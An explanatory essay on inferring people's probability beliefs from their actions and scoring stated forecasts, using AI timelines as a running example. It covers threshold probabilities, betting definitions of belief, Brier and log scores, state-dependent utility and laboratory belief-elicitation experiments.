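# Inferring probability beliefs from behaviour, and scoring them against stated forecasts

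## Stated forecasts, implicit beliefs and the threshold an act reveals

People disagree widely about how soon powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and how dangerous it will be. A *stated forecast* is a probability or date that someone gives explicitly for a defined event, such as a 20% chance that AI will match human experts by a certain year. Many public figures never make one, but they do save for retirement or stop saving, buy or sell shares, approve data centres, sign open letters, and raise one objection to a policy rather than another. An *implicit belief* is a probability, or a range of probabilities, that an observer attributes to someone because it would explain that person's actions.

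*Transformative AI* is AI that changes living standards or human survival on a very large scale. Some writers define the threshold by the rate of economic growth and others by the chance of extinction, so a belief about transformative AI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. *AI timelines* are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level. They are distinct from beliefs about danger, since someone can expect transformative AI in three years and expect it to go well. Behaviour often reflects both kinds of belief, which makes them hard to separate. For example, a person who stops paying into a pension may expect to be dead by 65 or may expect everyone to be rich.

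Observers infer probabilities from behaviour mostly because people's statements are poor evidence of what they believe. A minister who calls AI a serious risk may mean a probability of 1% or 50%. A wrong remark about 2040 also has almost no consequences for the speaker today. Incentives also affect what people say. A founder benefits from sounding sure that the technology is close when raising money, and that it is safe when a regulator is listening.

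The statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, made a more principled case for using people's conduct, rather than asking them, to find out which of two events they think more probable. He argued that a state of mind that shows only in answers to questions has no bearing on a theory of decision, and that if it also affects other conduct, some test of that conduct should detect it. He called such a test "behavioral interrogation".

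Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want or believe from their choices rather than their statements. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 version, the researcher observes what one person buys at various prices and incomes, and works out what that person would buy at others. Uncertainty makes this much harder, because the researcher must then infer both what the person wants and what the person expects. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Manski concluded that choices alone cannot settle both. He recommended asking people for probabilities, as economists who run surveys have increasingly done since the early 1990s, on matters such as job loss, crime and future income. This is good advice when people will answer frankly. But the head of an AI company talking to a reporter has more at stake than a survey respondent, so it is still useful to infer such a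 person's beliefs from conduct, although a single act can show only a little.

### What one act implies

Suppose an act costs *C* whether or not some event happens, and brings a benefit worth *B* if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the person's probability for the event. The expected net gain from acting is

*pB* − *C*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *C/B*. That ratio is the *threshold probability*, the probability at which the act becomes worth its cost. Someone who acts, and who weighs costs and gains in this way, presumably holds a belief of at least *C/B*. Someone who had the same option and declined it presumably holds a belief of at most *C/B*.

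A homeowner pays $300 for a year of flood insurance that would pay out $20,000. The threshold is 300/20,000, or 1.5%. If the homeowner is risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payout, the purchase implies that they think the probability of a flood that year is at least 1.5%. Someone who dreads a large loss may buy the policy at a lower probability.

The purchase gives only a lower bound on the buyer's belief. A homeowner who puts the chance of a flood at 2% and a neighbour who puts it at 60% would both buy the policy, so an observer can't tell their beliefs apart from the purchase alone. The observer needs to know what they would choose at other prices to narrow the range. If the homeowner bought the policy at $300 but would have refused it at $500, their belief lies between 1.5% and 2.5%.

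How much an observer learns from a choice also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 1.5%, buying rules out only beliefs below 1.5%, while refusing rules out everything above it. People who decline a cheap precaution against a great harm therefore reveal far more about their beliefs than people who take it. If the threshold is 80%, acting reveals more than declining.

The benefit *B* is the difference the act makes if the event happens, not the size of the event. The end of civilisation would be an enormous loss, but a signature with a one-in-a-million chance of averting it has a benefit only a millionth as large. An analyst who enters the whole loss as *B* gets a threshold near zero, and would then absurdly conclude that everyone who did not sign thinks the danger is almost impossible. If signing pleases a person's friends, its true cost may be zero or negative, and then the signature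 puts no lower bound on the person's belief.

The behaviour that bears on AI fits this scheme with varying ease:

- Bets fit best, because the terms name the event, the stake and the payoff.
- Personal finances are messier. Someone who expects catastrophe or abundance soon has reason to save less or borrow for longer, but people save and borrow for many other reasons.
- Bond prices pool the choices of a great many investors. They may carry expectations about AI through the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation.
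- Company spending on chips and data centres often has a visible cost and a payoff that outsiders can only guess at.
- With signatures, campaigns and the objections that people choose to raise, an observer has to guess at both cost and benefit. The better tool there may be the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the observed act is if the person holds one belief than if the person holds another.

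### Belief as a betting price

The idea that a choice can measure a belief took its modern form in the 1920s. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, set it out in a 1926 essay, published in 1931 after his death. By his own account, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had written a complete exposition by April 1928, and he published first. *The subjective theory* describes the two discoveries as completely independent.

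De Finetti's definition is the simpler one. It uses a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a person would be equally ready to buy or sell the ticket at $30, their probability for the event is defined as 30%. They must be ready to do either, because buying at $30 shows only that they think the ticket is worth at least $30, which is the threshold inference again, and selling at $30 shows only that they think it is worth at most $30. Being ready to do both shows that they value it at exactly $30.

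The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several ways in which inferring beliefs from bets can fail. A person may refuse to bet at all, or may buy a bet only below $20 and sell it only above $40, perhaps because the belief itself is imprecise. People may also bet to mislead others. The size of the stake matters too, because a dollar means more to a poor person than to Bill Gates. De Finetti suggested keeping stakes small, but Ramsey had pointed out that people may not bother about trifles. Some winnings would also be useless to the winner. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end, and stood to collect a million pounds if it did. That is an extreme case of *state-dependent utility*, in which money is worth more to a person if one outcome happens than if another does. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023)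 makes the general point that bets identify beliefs only if the analyst assumes that utility does not depend on the outcome in this way.

Betting prices also give people a reason to keep their beliefs consistent. Suppose someone would buy or sell three tickets, each paying $100 if it wins: one on transformative AI arriving before 2030 for $30, one on its arriving in the 2030s for $40, and one that pays in either case for $60. A trader can buy the third ticket from this person for $60 and sell them the first two for $70. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the trader keeps $10. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss a *Dutch book*. An observer who infers two beliefs from two acts by the same person can find a similar inconsistency. The person's beliefs may be inconsistent, or the observer may have misjudged what the person stood to gain or lose.

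Ramsey described probability as "a measurement of belief *qua* basis of action". He considered betting "fundamentally sound" as a way of measuring it, but he saw its limits, and his own test relies on preferences alone. It starts from a proposition whose truth the person does not care about, such as the fall of a coin. The person compares two gambles: the better prize on heads and the worse on tails, or the reverse. Anyone who is indifferent between the gambles gives heads a probability of one half. With that as a yardstick, and some assumptions about consistency, Ramsey could place outcomes on a scale of desirability, *u*, and then measure other beliefs. Suppose a person is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that brings a good outcome if *X* is true and a bad one if *X* is false. Then

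P(*X*) = [*u*(middling) − *u*(bad)] / [*u*(good) − *u*(bad)].

If the middling outcome is worth 30, the bad one 0 and the good one 100, the person's degree of belief in *X* is 30%. The threshold *C/B* is a special case. Doing nothing is the middling outcome, worth 0. Paying without receiving the benefit is the bad one, worth −*C*, and paying and receiving it is the good one, worth *B* − *C*. The fraction is therefore *C/B*.

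Savage gives the example of a man about to open a brown egg and a white one. An experimenter asks him to guess that one or the other is good, offers him a dollar if he is right, and promises to exchange both eggs for good ones in any event. If he stakes his chance of the dollar on the brown egg, he thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good. The exchange removes his interest in the eggs themselves, so only the dollar depends on his guess. Nobody can promise to reverse a global catastrophe, which is a large part of why bets on catastrophe are so hard to interpret.

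The egg test ranks events by probability but doesn't put a number on them. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) sets out the conditions for inferring even the ranking: every event needs a security that pays $1 if it happens, the person must prefer $1 to nothing, and the analyst must see how the person ranks the securities when they are free. Savage got from rankings to numbers by dividing the world into many small events, such as the possible sequences of heads and tails from a coin. Suppose someone who thinks the coin is fair would rather stake the dollar on an event than on three heads in a row, but would rather stake it on two heads in a row than on the event. That person's probability for the event then lies between 1/8 and 1/4, and finer divisions narrow the range.

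Outside the laboratory, nobody offers people such a menu of choices, and a single choice reveals only which option they liked best. Savage gave the example of a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, offering him the shower or the beer won't show which of them he originally preferred, because he now has the swim as well, which may change his preference. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having him rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever of those two he ranked higher. People who watch investors and AI companies can't do this, so they see only the option chosen and must guess what the alternatives were.

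### Scoring a stated forecast

Anyone can grade a stated forecast once the outcome is known, which is a great advantage over an implicit belief. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score for a set of forecasts is the mean of their individual scores, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

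The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a grading method that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

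A little algebra shows why honesty pays under this score. If a person believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, the modern score that the person should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

The *log score* is strictly proper too. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. The online guide *Scoring Rules* credits it to the statistician I. J. Good and uses the natural logarithm. A forecast of 70% then scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not.

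The Brier and log scores differ most over confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score minus infinity. For catastrophes that most people think improbable, the choice of score can therefore determine whose forecasts look bad. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score.

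Neither formula applies directly to someone who has only acted, because both need a single probability. The homeowner with flood cover has implied only that the probability of a flood is at least 1.5%. If an observer picks a number from that range, such as 2% or 60%, the formula scores the observer's choice, not the homeowner's belief. However, once the observer knows whether the flood came, they can calculate the loss from acting, or from not acting, at that one threshold. This loss is the *threshold score*.

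## Why the same act can fit different beliefs

The threshold *C/B* is correct only if a dollar is worth the same to a person whether or not the event happens. When a dollar's value depends on the event, as it often does, people with very different beliefs can act the same way.

A ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and a person with belief *p* pays *q* dollars for it. If the event happens, the person gains 1 − *q*, and each dollar is worth *v*₁ to them. If it does not, the person loses *q*, and each dollar is worth *v*₀. The highest price they would pay is the one at which the expected gain equals the expected loss:

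*p* × *v*₁ × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *v*₀ × *q*.

Rearranging gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*v*₁/*v*₀).

The odds that an observer would infer from the price equal the person's true odds multiplied by the value of a dollar to that person if the event happens, divided by its value if the event does not happen. The bet has to be small, because a large win or loss would itself change the value of a further dollar.

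Suppose the person believes the event has a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7, and money would be worth half as much to them if it happened. The revealed odds are 3 to 14, so they would pay at most 3/17 of a dollar, or about 17.6 cents. An observer who ignores the ratio would infer a belief of 17.6%. Other beliefs fit the same price equally well:

| Worth of a dollar if the event happens, relative to if it does not | Belief that fits a price of 17.6 cents |
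|---|---|
| Twice as much | 9.7% |
| The same | 17.6% |
| Half as much | 30% |
| A tenth as much | 68.2% |

For transformative AI, even the direction of the error depends on the person. A translator who expects to lose all work to AI would need money more in that future, and might pay more for the ticket than their belief alone would justify. Someone with a fortune in chip shares would need it less. If the event is human extinction, the ratio is zero because nobody will be left to spend the winnings, so the price is zero at any belief short of certainty. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 90% and one who puts it at one in a million would both refuse to pay a cent for the ticket, and both would sell it for a cent. This is why people who bet on extinction usually arrange for the sceptic to pay in advance.

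*Belief identification by proxy*, by the economist Elias Tsakas, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness and may recover within a year. For $10,000 she can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and going without. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must believe he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers. If a dollar would then be worth 81 times as much to her, her indifference fits a belief that his chance is only 10%. That ratio is extreme, but a threefold difference would still lower the inferred chance from 90% to 75%.

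In the standard theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its utility and adding up the results. Only those products affect her choices, so an analyst can raise the probability of one outcome, scale down the utility of everything that happens in it, and predict exactly the same choices. Watching her make more bets would therefore not reveal which probabilities she believes. In letters to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but wrote that "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

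Some forms of the problem do leave traces. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and works out how he would bet if her death would change him in various ways:

- The downhearted husband would enjoy every dollar half as much. If he thinks her chances are even, he will pay only 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she dies.
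- The devastated husband would no longer care about money at all. He will pay nothing for that ticket, even if he thinks her death as likely as not.
- The cautious husband would become more averse to risk. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event that he gives a 10% chance, and in which she lives, than on her death, which he gives 50%. With $9 at stake he would rather bet on her death.
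- The ascetic husband would want to have less money.

The cautious and ascetic husbands violate Savage's consistency conditions, so an analyst who saw enough of their bets would notice the inconsistency. The downhearted and devastated husbands satisfy every condition, and their bets look exactly like those of a man who expects his wife to live and cares about money equally whether or not she does.

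A model with the wrong belief and the wrong utility still predicts a person's bets correctly, so some theorists have replied that the true belief doesn't matter. But as Tsakas (2022) points out in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an investor may want to know a property expert's view of house prices rather than predict whether the expert will buy a house. That requires the expert's true belief. Comparing an AI executive's implicit belief with a stated forecast likewise requires the executive's true belief.

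### Remedies and what they assume

Paying people for accurate forecasts does not avoid the problem, because scores such as the Brier score make an honest forecast the best choice only for people with no stake in the event. *Belief identification by proxy* derives the same odds formula for payments based on the Brier score. For example, a person who believes the event has a 30% chance, and to whom money is worth half as much if it happens, does best by announcing 17.6%.

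Experimenters usually assume that their subjects have no such stake. That may be reasonable when a public figure makes a small bet on whether an AI model will pass some benchmark, if the person holds no shares in the model's developer and has not staked their reputation on the answer. The assumption is much harder to believe when the event is the arrival of transformative AI. Economists have proposed several ways to do without it.

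| Remedy | What it assumes | Could it work for a public figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer larger and larger prizes, so that the answers approach the true belief | Utility has limits in every outcome, and someone can pay enormous sums | Only with imaginary prizes |
| Measure the person's hidden financial stakes, then correct for them | The person's only stakes are financial | Partly, since some shareholdings are public |
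| Watch many similar decisions, each made after a fresh piece of evidence | The decisions are independent repetitions | No, if the event can happen only once |
| Ask for preferences between imaginary situations | The answers are sincere and fit the person's real choices | Yes, in a frank interview |

In the method of imaginary situations, which Edi Karni and David Schmeidler developed, the analyst asks Mr Smith to compare situations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed", and lotteries over them with stated chances. Because the analyst supplies the chances, Mr Smith's answers don't depend on his own belief and reveal only what money is worth to him in each outcome. The analyst can then divide that value out of his real bets to find his belief. This works for the downhearted husband, but for the devastated one it can show only that he may be refusing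 to bet because he is indifferent to money, not because he believes his wife is safe. Baccelli points out that nobody can actually choose between a wife who has lived and a wife who has died, so the answers are not choices in the economist's sense. An observer who turned to behaviour because they distrusted what people say would therefore still be relying on what people say. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some similar way when the person cannot influence the event.

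Tsakas's own remedy still pays for answers. The husband enters a drug trial, with a 50% chance of the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo, and his wife does not know which he receives. The analyst asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. Once his health is known, she has no reason to care what was in the pill, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way, and a payment for accuracy gives her a reason to answer honestly. Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. The overall chance of the drug is 50%, which is a quarter of the way from 40% to 80%, so she must believe he has a 25% chance of recovering in the trial. The chance that he both receives the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. Since the chance of the placebo is 50%, she must think that his chance of recovery without the drug is 5/50, or 10%.

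The method assumes that she cares about the drug only for its effect on his health, that she believes the 50% figure, and that she thinks the drug, unlike the placebo, makes a difference. She must also reason well about conditional probabilities. When no trial is available, Tsakas suggests showing people a prediction that may be genuine or may be noise, and asking how likely it is to be genuine given each possible outcome. He proposes this for partisan voters and for financial analysts whose shareholdings are secret, and AI executives resemble both. An interviewer could show an executive a prediction that transformative AI will arrive by 2035, with a known chance that it came from an expert rather than a coin toss. The executive would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to pay in 2035. This method also fails for extinction, because nobody could be paid for an accurate answer about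 that outcome.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes a weaker test, which reveals only whether a report is too high or too low. A Democrat reports a probability that the Democratic candidate will win an election, and a more accurate report gives her a better chance of a fixed prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, she gets the prize and the candidate's campaign gets a donation if the coin lands heads, and neither gets anything if it lands tails. In the second, she gets the prize on heads and the campaign gets the donation on tails. If the prize is worth more to her when her candidate wins, she will want the prize and the donation to come together, because the donation makes that win more likely. Choosing the first toss therefore shows that she reported too high a probability, and choosing the second shows that she reported too low a one.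 The test requires the analyst to be able to make the event more likely, which is easy enough for an election, but few interviewers could do it for transformative AI.

### Risk, ambiguity, impatience and influence

*Risk aversion* is a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payout. Suppose the homeowner with flood insurance has a total wealth of $25,000, that a flood would destroy $20,000 of it, and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. They would then pay $300 for full cover if they believed the chance of a flood was above 0.75%, half the 1.5% threshold of a risk-neutral buyer. Risk aversion makes people more willing to insure and less willing to gamble, so an observer has to know whether an act is insurance or a gamble. De Finetti's small stakes mostly remove this distortion, but they don't remove the effect of state-dependent utility, which applies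 to even the smallest bet.

*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of betting when the odds are unknown. Someone might pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, but only 40 cents for a $1 ticket on drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. They might also pay only 40 cents for a ticket on black. One of the two urn tickets must win, but the two prices add up to only 80 cents. An observer who saw only the bet on red would infer that the person gives red a 40% chance, while one who saw only the bet on black would infer 60%. Nobody knows the odds of transformative AI, so a refusal to bet on it at 20 cents may reflect only ambiguity aversion.

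With enough bets, an analyst can partly allow for ambiguity aversion. In *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank propose a test that works even for people whose beliefs do not add up to 100%. Someone who treats $40 as halfway in value between $0 and $100 when betting on one event should do the same when betting on another. However, the downhearted husband would pass this test, because halving the value of every sum still leaves $40 halfway between $0 and $100.

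Impatience lowers prices too. Suppose a ticket pays $1 in ten years if an event has happened, and the buyer discounts future money at 5% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so a buyer who thinks the event has a 30% chance would pay about 18 cents. That is very close to the 17.6 cents offered by the person who also believes 30% but values money half as much if the event happens, and an observer cannot tell from the price alone which explanation is right. If the same buyer would pay 43 cents for a ticket that pays if the event has not happened, the observer can divide 18 by the total of 61 and recover the 30%. This correction works because impatience lowers both prices in the same proportion, whereas a catastrophe or abundance that made money less valuable if the event happened would lower only the first ticket's price. Interest rates also reflect both impatience and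 expectations, on a much larger scale.

People can also influence the events they bet on. Baccelli takes an example from the economist Jacques Drèze, in which an archer will receive $100 if he misses a target. He will accept the bet eagerly and then miss on purpose, so the bet reveals little about how well he thinks he can shoot. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) argue more generally, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, that how likely someone thinks an event is can differ from how likely they think it would be if they bet on it, and that a rational bettor acts on the second belief. The offer of a bet can also be evidence about the event, as when a stranger seems suspiciously keen to take the other side. The two beliefs match when the person expects the bet to have no effect on the event and learns nothing about it from the offer.

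AI companies are in much the same position as the archer, except that they are trying to hit the target. A company might think that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 if it builds no more data centres, and a 30% chance if it does. Its spending reflects the 30%, while an outside forecaster asked about 2030 has to average over everything the company might do.

Some theorists treat a person's efforts to bring about an outcome as further evidence of what they believe. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) rejects the view that the problem can be solved only for people who can influence the outcome. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) adds that the same choices also fit models whose components vary with the act a person chooses, which makes it even less certain what the person believes.

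### Asking people, and reporting a range

The *ultimatum game*, a standard experiment, shows why Manski recommended asking people for probabilities. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If they refuse, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers $5, which is sure to be accepted. A selfish proposer would prefer this to offering $2 if they thought $2 had less than a 62.5% chance of acceptance, because a 62.5% chance of keeping $8 is worth $5 on average. A proposer who thought the other player would almost certainly accept $2 might still offer $5 out of fairness. An observer can't tell these two proposers apart from the offer alone, but could by asking how likely they thought the other player was to accept $2.

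Economists had usually dealt with this by assuming what people expected, often that their expectations were correct, and then working out what they wanted. Manski wanted them to use people's answers to test or relax those assumptions. The economist Adeline Delavande did this with contraception. She combined women's stated chances of pregnancy under various methods with the methods they chose, and inferred how much they wanted to avoid pregnancy. *Belief identification by proxy* cites her study as an example of useful work that depends on accurate answers from women with an obvious stake in the outcome. The odds formula doesn't apply to survey answers that carry no payment, but people then have no financial reason to think hard or be candid.

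Manski has also long urged researchers to report the range of conclusions that their data and credible assumptions support, rather than a single number that depends on an assumption few would believe. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. For the ticket that sold at 17.6 cents, suppose an observer is sure only that a dollar would be worth between a tenth as much and the same amount if the event happened as if it did not. That observer should report a belief between 17.6% and 68.2%. One who can defend a lower limit of half as much should report 17.6% to 30%. With no limits on the dollar's relative value, the price is compatible with any belief strictly between 0% and 100%. A range is usually the most honest way to report a public figure's implicit belief, although it will often be disappointingly wide.

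### When people make mistakes

The odds formula assumes that people act sensibly on what they believe and want. But someone may go without flood insurance because they think a flood unlikely, because they don't mind losing the house, or because they never got round to filling in the form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to choose between such explanations.

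Some AI systems learn what people want by watching what they do. One model of this learning divides the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and do whatever the person did.

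Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. In a third, the person wants the reverse and gets every decision wrong. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any adequate explanation must already contain. A sensible account also has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what this person will pay for chocolate. Reversing a sensible account, so that the person has the opposite goals and makes the opposite mistakes, adds almost nothing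 to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments.

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few such assumptions about goals and planning, enough data might settle the rest. Owain Evans and colleagues had already inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, by specifying in advance what form the bias could take.

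Inferring implicit beliefs can require only modest assumptions. Suppose homeowners buy flood insurance 90% of the time when their own beliefs make it worthwhile, and 20% of the time when they do not. A purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of a belief above the threshold, *C/B*. An observer who began with even odds should now be about 82% confident that the homeowner's belief is above it. The purchase no longer guarantees this, but it is still evidence. For acts as unusual as founding an AI company, though, there is very little to base such percentages on.

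The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), reject the idea that belief is a disposition to bet. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences but still thinks some things more likely than others. No bet could attract him, so no betting price could express what he believes. They suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept, without defining it through preferences or bets. The devastated husband is a more ordinary case that supports their view. If his belief were just his readiness to bet, he would be certain that his wife will survive, but he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

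## Experiments comparing what people and language models say with what they do

Experimenters can collect both a person's stated probability and their behaviour, whereas observers of public figures rarely have the stated probability. An experimenter asks someone how likely an event is, offers a choice whose outcome depends on the event, and checks whether the choice fits the answer. Many of these experiments use simple games in which each player has to guess what an opponent will do. The experimenter sets the payoffs, and the result arrives within minutes. A dollar is also worth the same to a player whichever move the opponent makes, so state-dependent utility is hardly a concern.

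### Guessing an opponent's move

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, the economists Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002) had pairs of people play the same game 60 times. Each player had two moves, and one player's gain was the other's loss. Before each round, the players stated how likely the opponent was to make each move, and earned money for accuracy under a rule much like the Brier score. About three-quarters of the time, they chose the best move given their stated belief, compared with the half expected from choosing at random. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated implicit beliefs from the opponent's past moves. These changed slowly, while the stated beliefs varied widely from round to round, and the stated beliefs explained the players' moves better.

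People were less consistent in games they had no chance to practise. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) gave players 14 games with three moves each. On average, players failed to choose the best move against their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would fail in two-thirds of them, so the stated beliefs predicted the moves only modestly well. Careless mistakes do not seem to explain the mismatch. In their 2004 working paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allows for noise in both tasks, and still rejected the hypothesis that the moves and the statements came from the same beliefs.

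Players' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves did. For example, a player might pick the move with the best average payoff, as if the opponent were choosing at random. When asked what the opponent will do, the same player looks at the opponent's payoffs and predicts a sensible move. An observer who saw only the player's move would wrongly conclude that the player expected the opponent to choose at random. Someone who forecasts transformative AI by 2035 and keeps paying into a 30-year savings plan may likewise never have considered the two questions together.

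Mismatches are also more common when people are unsure of their own beliefs. When Wolff and Folli (2024) made some players' beliefs more uncertain, those players more often made choices that contradicted what they had stated. Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which people draw a fresh sample of impressions each time they need a belief, so the belief behind an answer can differ from the belief behind a choice made a minute later. On this account, someone whose AI timelines waver between five and fifty years could easily state one timeline and act on another without being insincere.

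### When the question changes the act

Comparing people's stated beliefs with their actions assumes that asking for the beliefs doesn't change the actions. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested that assumption with a game that had deliberately lopsided payoffs. One player chose up or down, and the opponent chose left or right. The player earned $3.80 if the choices were up and left, 20 cents if they were down and right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent earned 20 cents if the choices were up and right or down and left.

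Up is the better move whenever the probability of left is above 0.20/(0.20 + 3.80), or 5%. We therefore learn almost nothing about a player's belief from a single choice of up, while a choice of down shows that it is below 5%, if the player cares only about the payoff in that round. To estimate implicit beliefs more precisely, Rutström and Wilcox had each pair play 36 rounds and fitted a model to the whole sequence of moves. The model gives each player a starting belief and a running tally of the opponent's moves, in which recent moves count for more. It also lets the player notice how the opponent tends to react to what has just happened. In the model, the player chooses up more often when its expected advantage is larger.

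Some players answered no questions. A second group guessed the opponent's move before each round, without payment. A third group stated the chances in tenths and could earn up to ten cents a round for accuracy. The estimates in this table are for the players who could win $3.80.

| Question before each round | People in the group | Implicit starting belief that the opponent would go left | Opponents who went left in round one |
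|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 89% | 40% |
| Which move do you expect? (unpaid) | 92 | 62% | 22% |
| How likely is each move? (paid) | 92 | 45% | 35% |

The 89% is very imprecise, with a standard error of 29 percentage points, but Rutström and Wilcox found clear differences in moves between players who answered paid questions and players who answered none. The model also fitted the paid group's moves better. Players who answered no questions needed perhaps 20 rounds before their implicit beliefs became as accurate as the paid group's were at the start. Asking for unpaid guesses had no significant effect compared with asking nothing. In the 2009 published version, Rutström and Wilcox stress that the effect of paid questions appeared only in early rounds and only for players with strongly unequal payoffs.

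Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the $3.80 prize draws players to choose "up" before they have thought about the opponent, and that having to state a probability makes them consider why an opponent would choose "left". Nyarko and Schotter used less lopsided payoffs, which might explain why they didn't find that asking for beliefs changed play, though Rutström and Wilcox add that their own experiment was better designed to detect such an effect. The economist Rachel Croson had found that asking for beliefs changed play in a prisoner's dilemma, where players are torn between cooperating and taking advantage of each other.

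Rutström and Wilcox found that implicit beliefs predicted the players' moves better than stated beliefs did, contrary to Nyarko and Schotter's result. The comparison somewhat favours the implicit beliefs, because Rutström and Wilcox fitted three additional parameters to the same moves they were trying to explain. Still, they argue well against treating a paid answer as the true belief. If much of the thinking behind a move is unconscious, a player who is asked for a probability has to estimate their own belief, and can get it wrong.

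Schotter and Trevino (2013) reviewed the experimental literature in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* and concluded that the beliefs people state in laboratories are meaningful despite the problems. But an executive who has never put a number on the risk from AI may act on a different belief from the one they would state, and asking them for a number might change what they do next.

### Five dollars before the end of the world

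Family Radio, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that Judgment Day would arrive on May 21, 2011. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) used the date to test the beliefs of the broadcaster's followers. Shortly beforehand, they offered a small group of followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, when the date would have passed. To their knowledge, they were the first to use financial incentives to measure religious beliefs.

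Let *p* be a follower's probability that the world as we know it will end on the date, *X* the later sum, and *d* the value today of a dollar promised in four weeks if the world continues. Money is worthless if the prophecy comes true, so a risk-neutral follower should take the $5 if

5 > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *X*, which means *p* > 1 − 5/(*dX*).

If the follower barely discounts for waiting, taking the $5 over the $500 implies a belief above 99%. Even if a dollar in four weeks were worth only 50 cents to the follower today, the belief would have to be above 98%.

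This offer, unlike an ordinary bet on doomsday, gives the believer money while there is still time to spend it. The analyst also doesn't have to guess how much a dollar is worth after the event, because under the prophecy it is worth nothing. Ordinary impatience cannot explain much, because the wait is only four weeks. Someone who expected the world to continue would turn down the $500 only if they valued money 100 times as much today as in four weeks.

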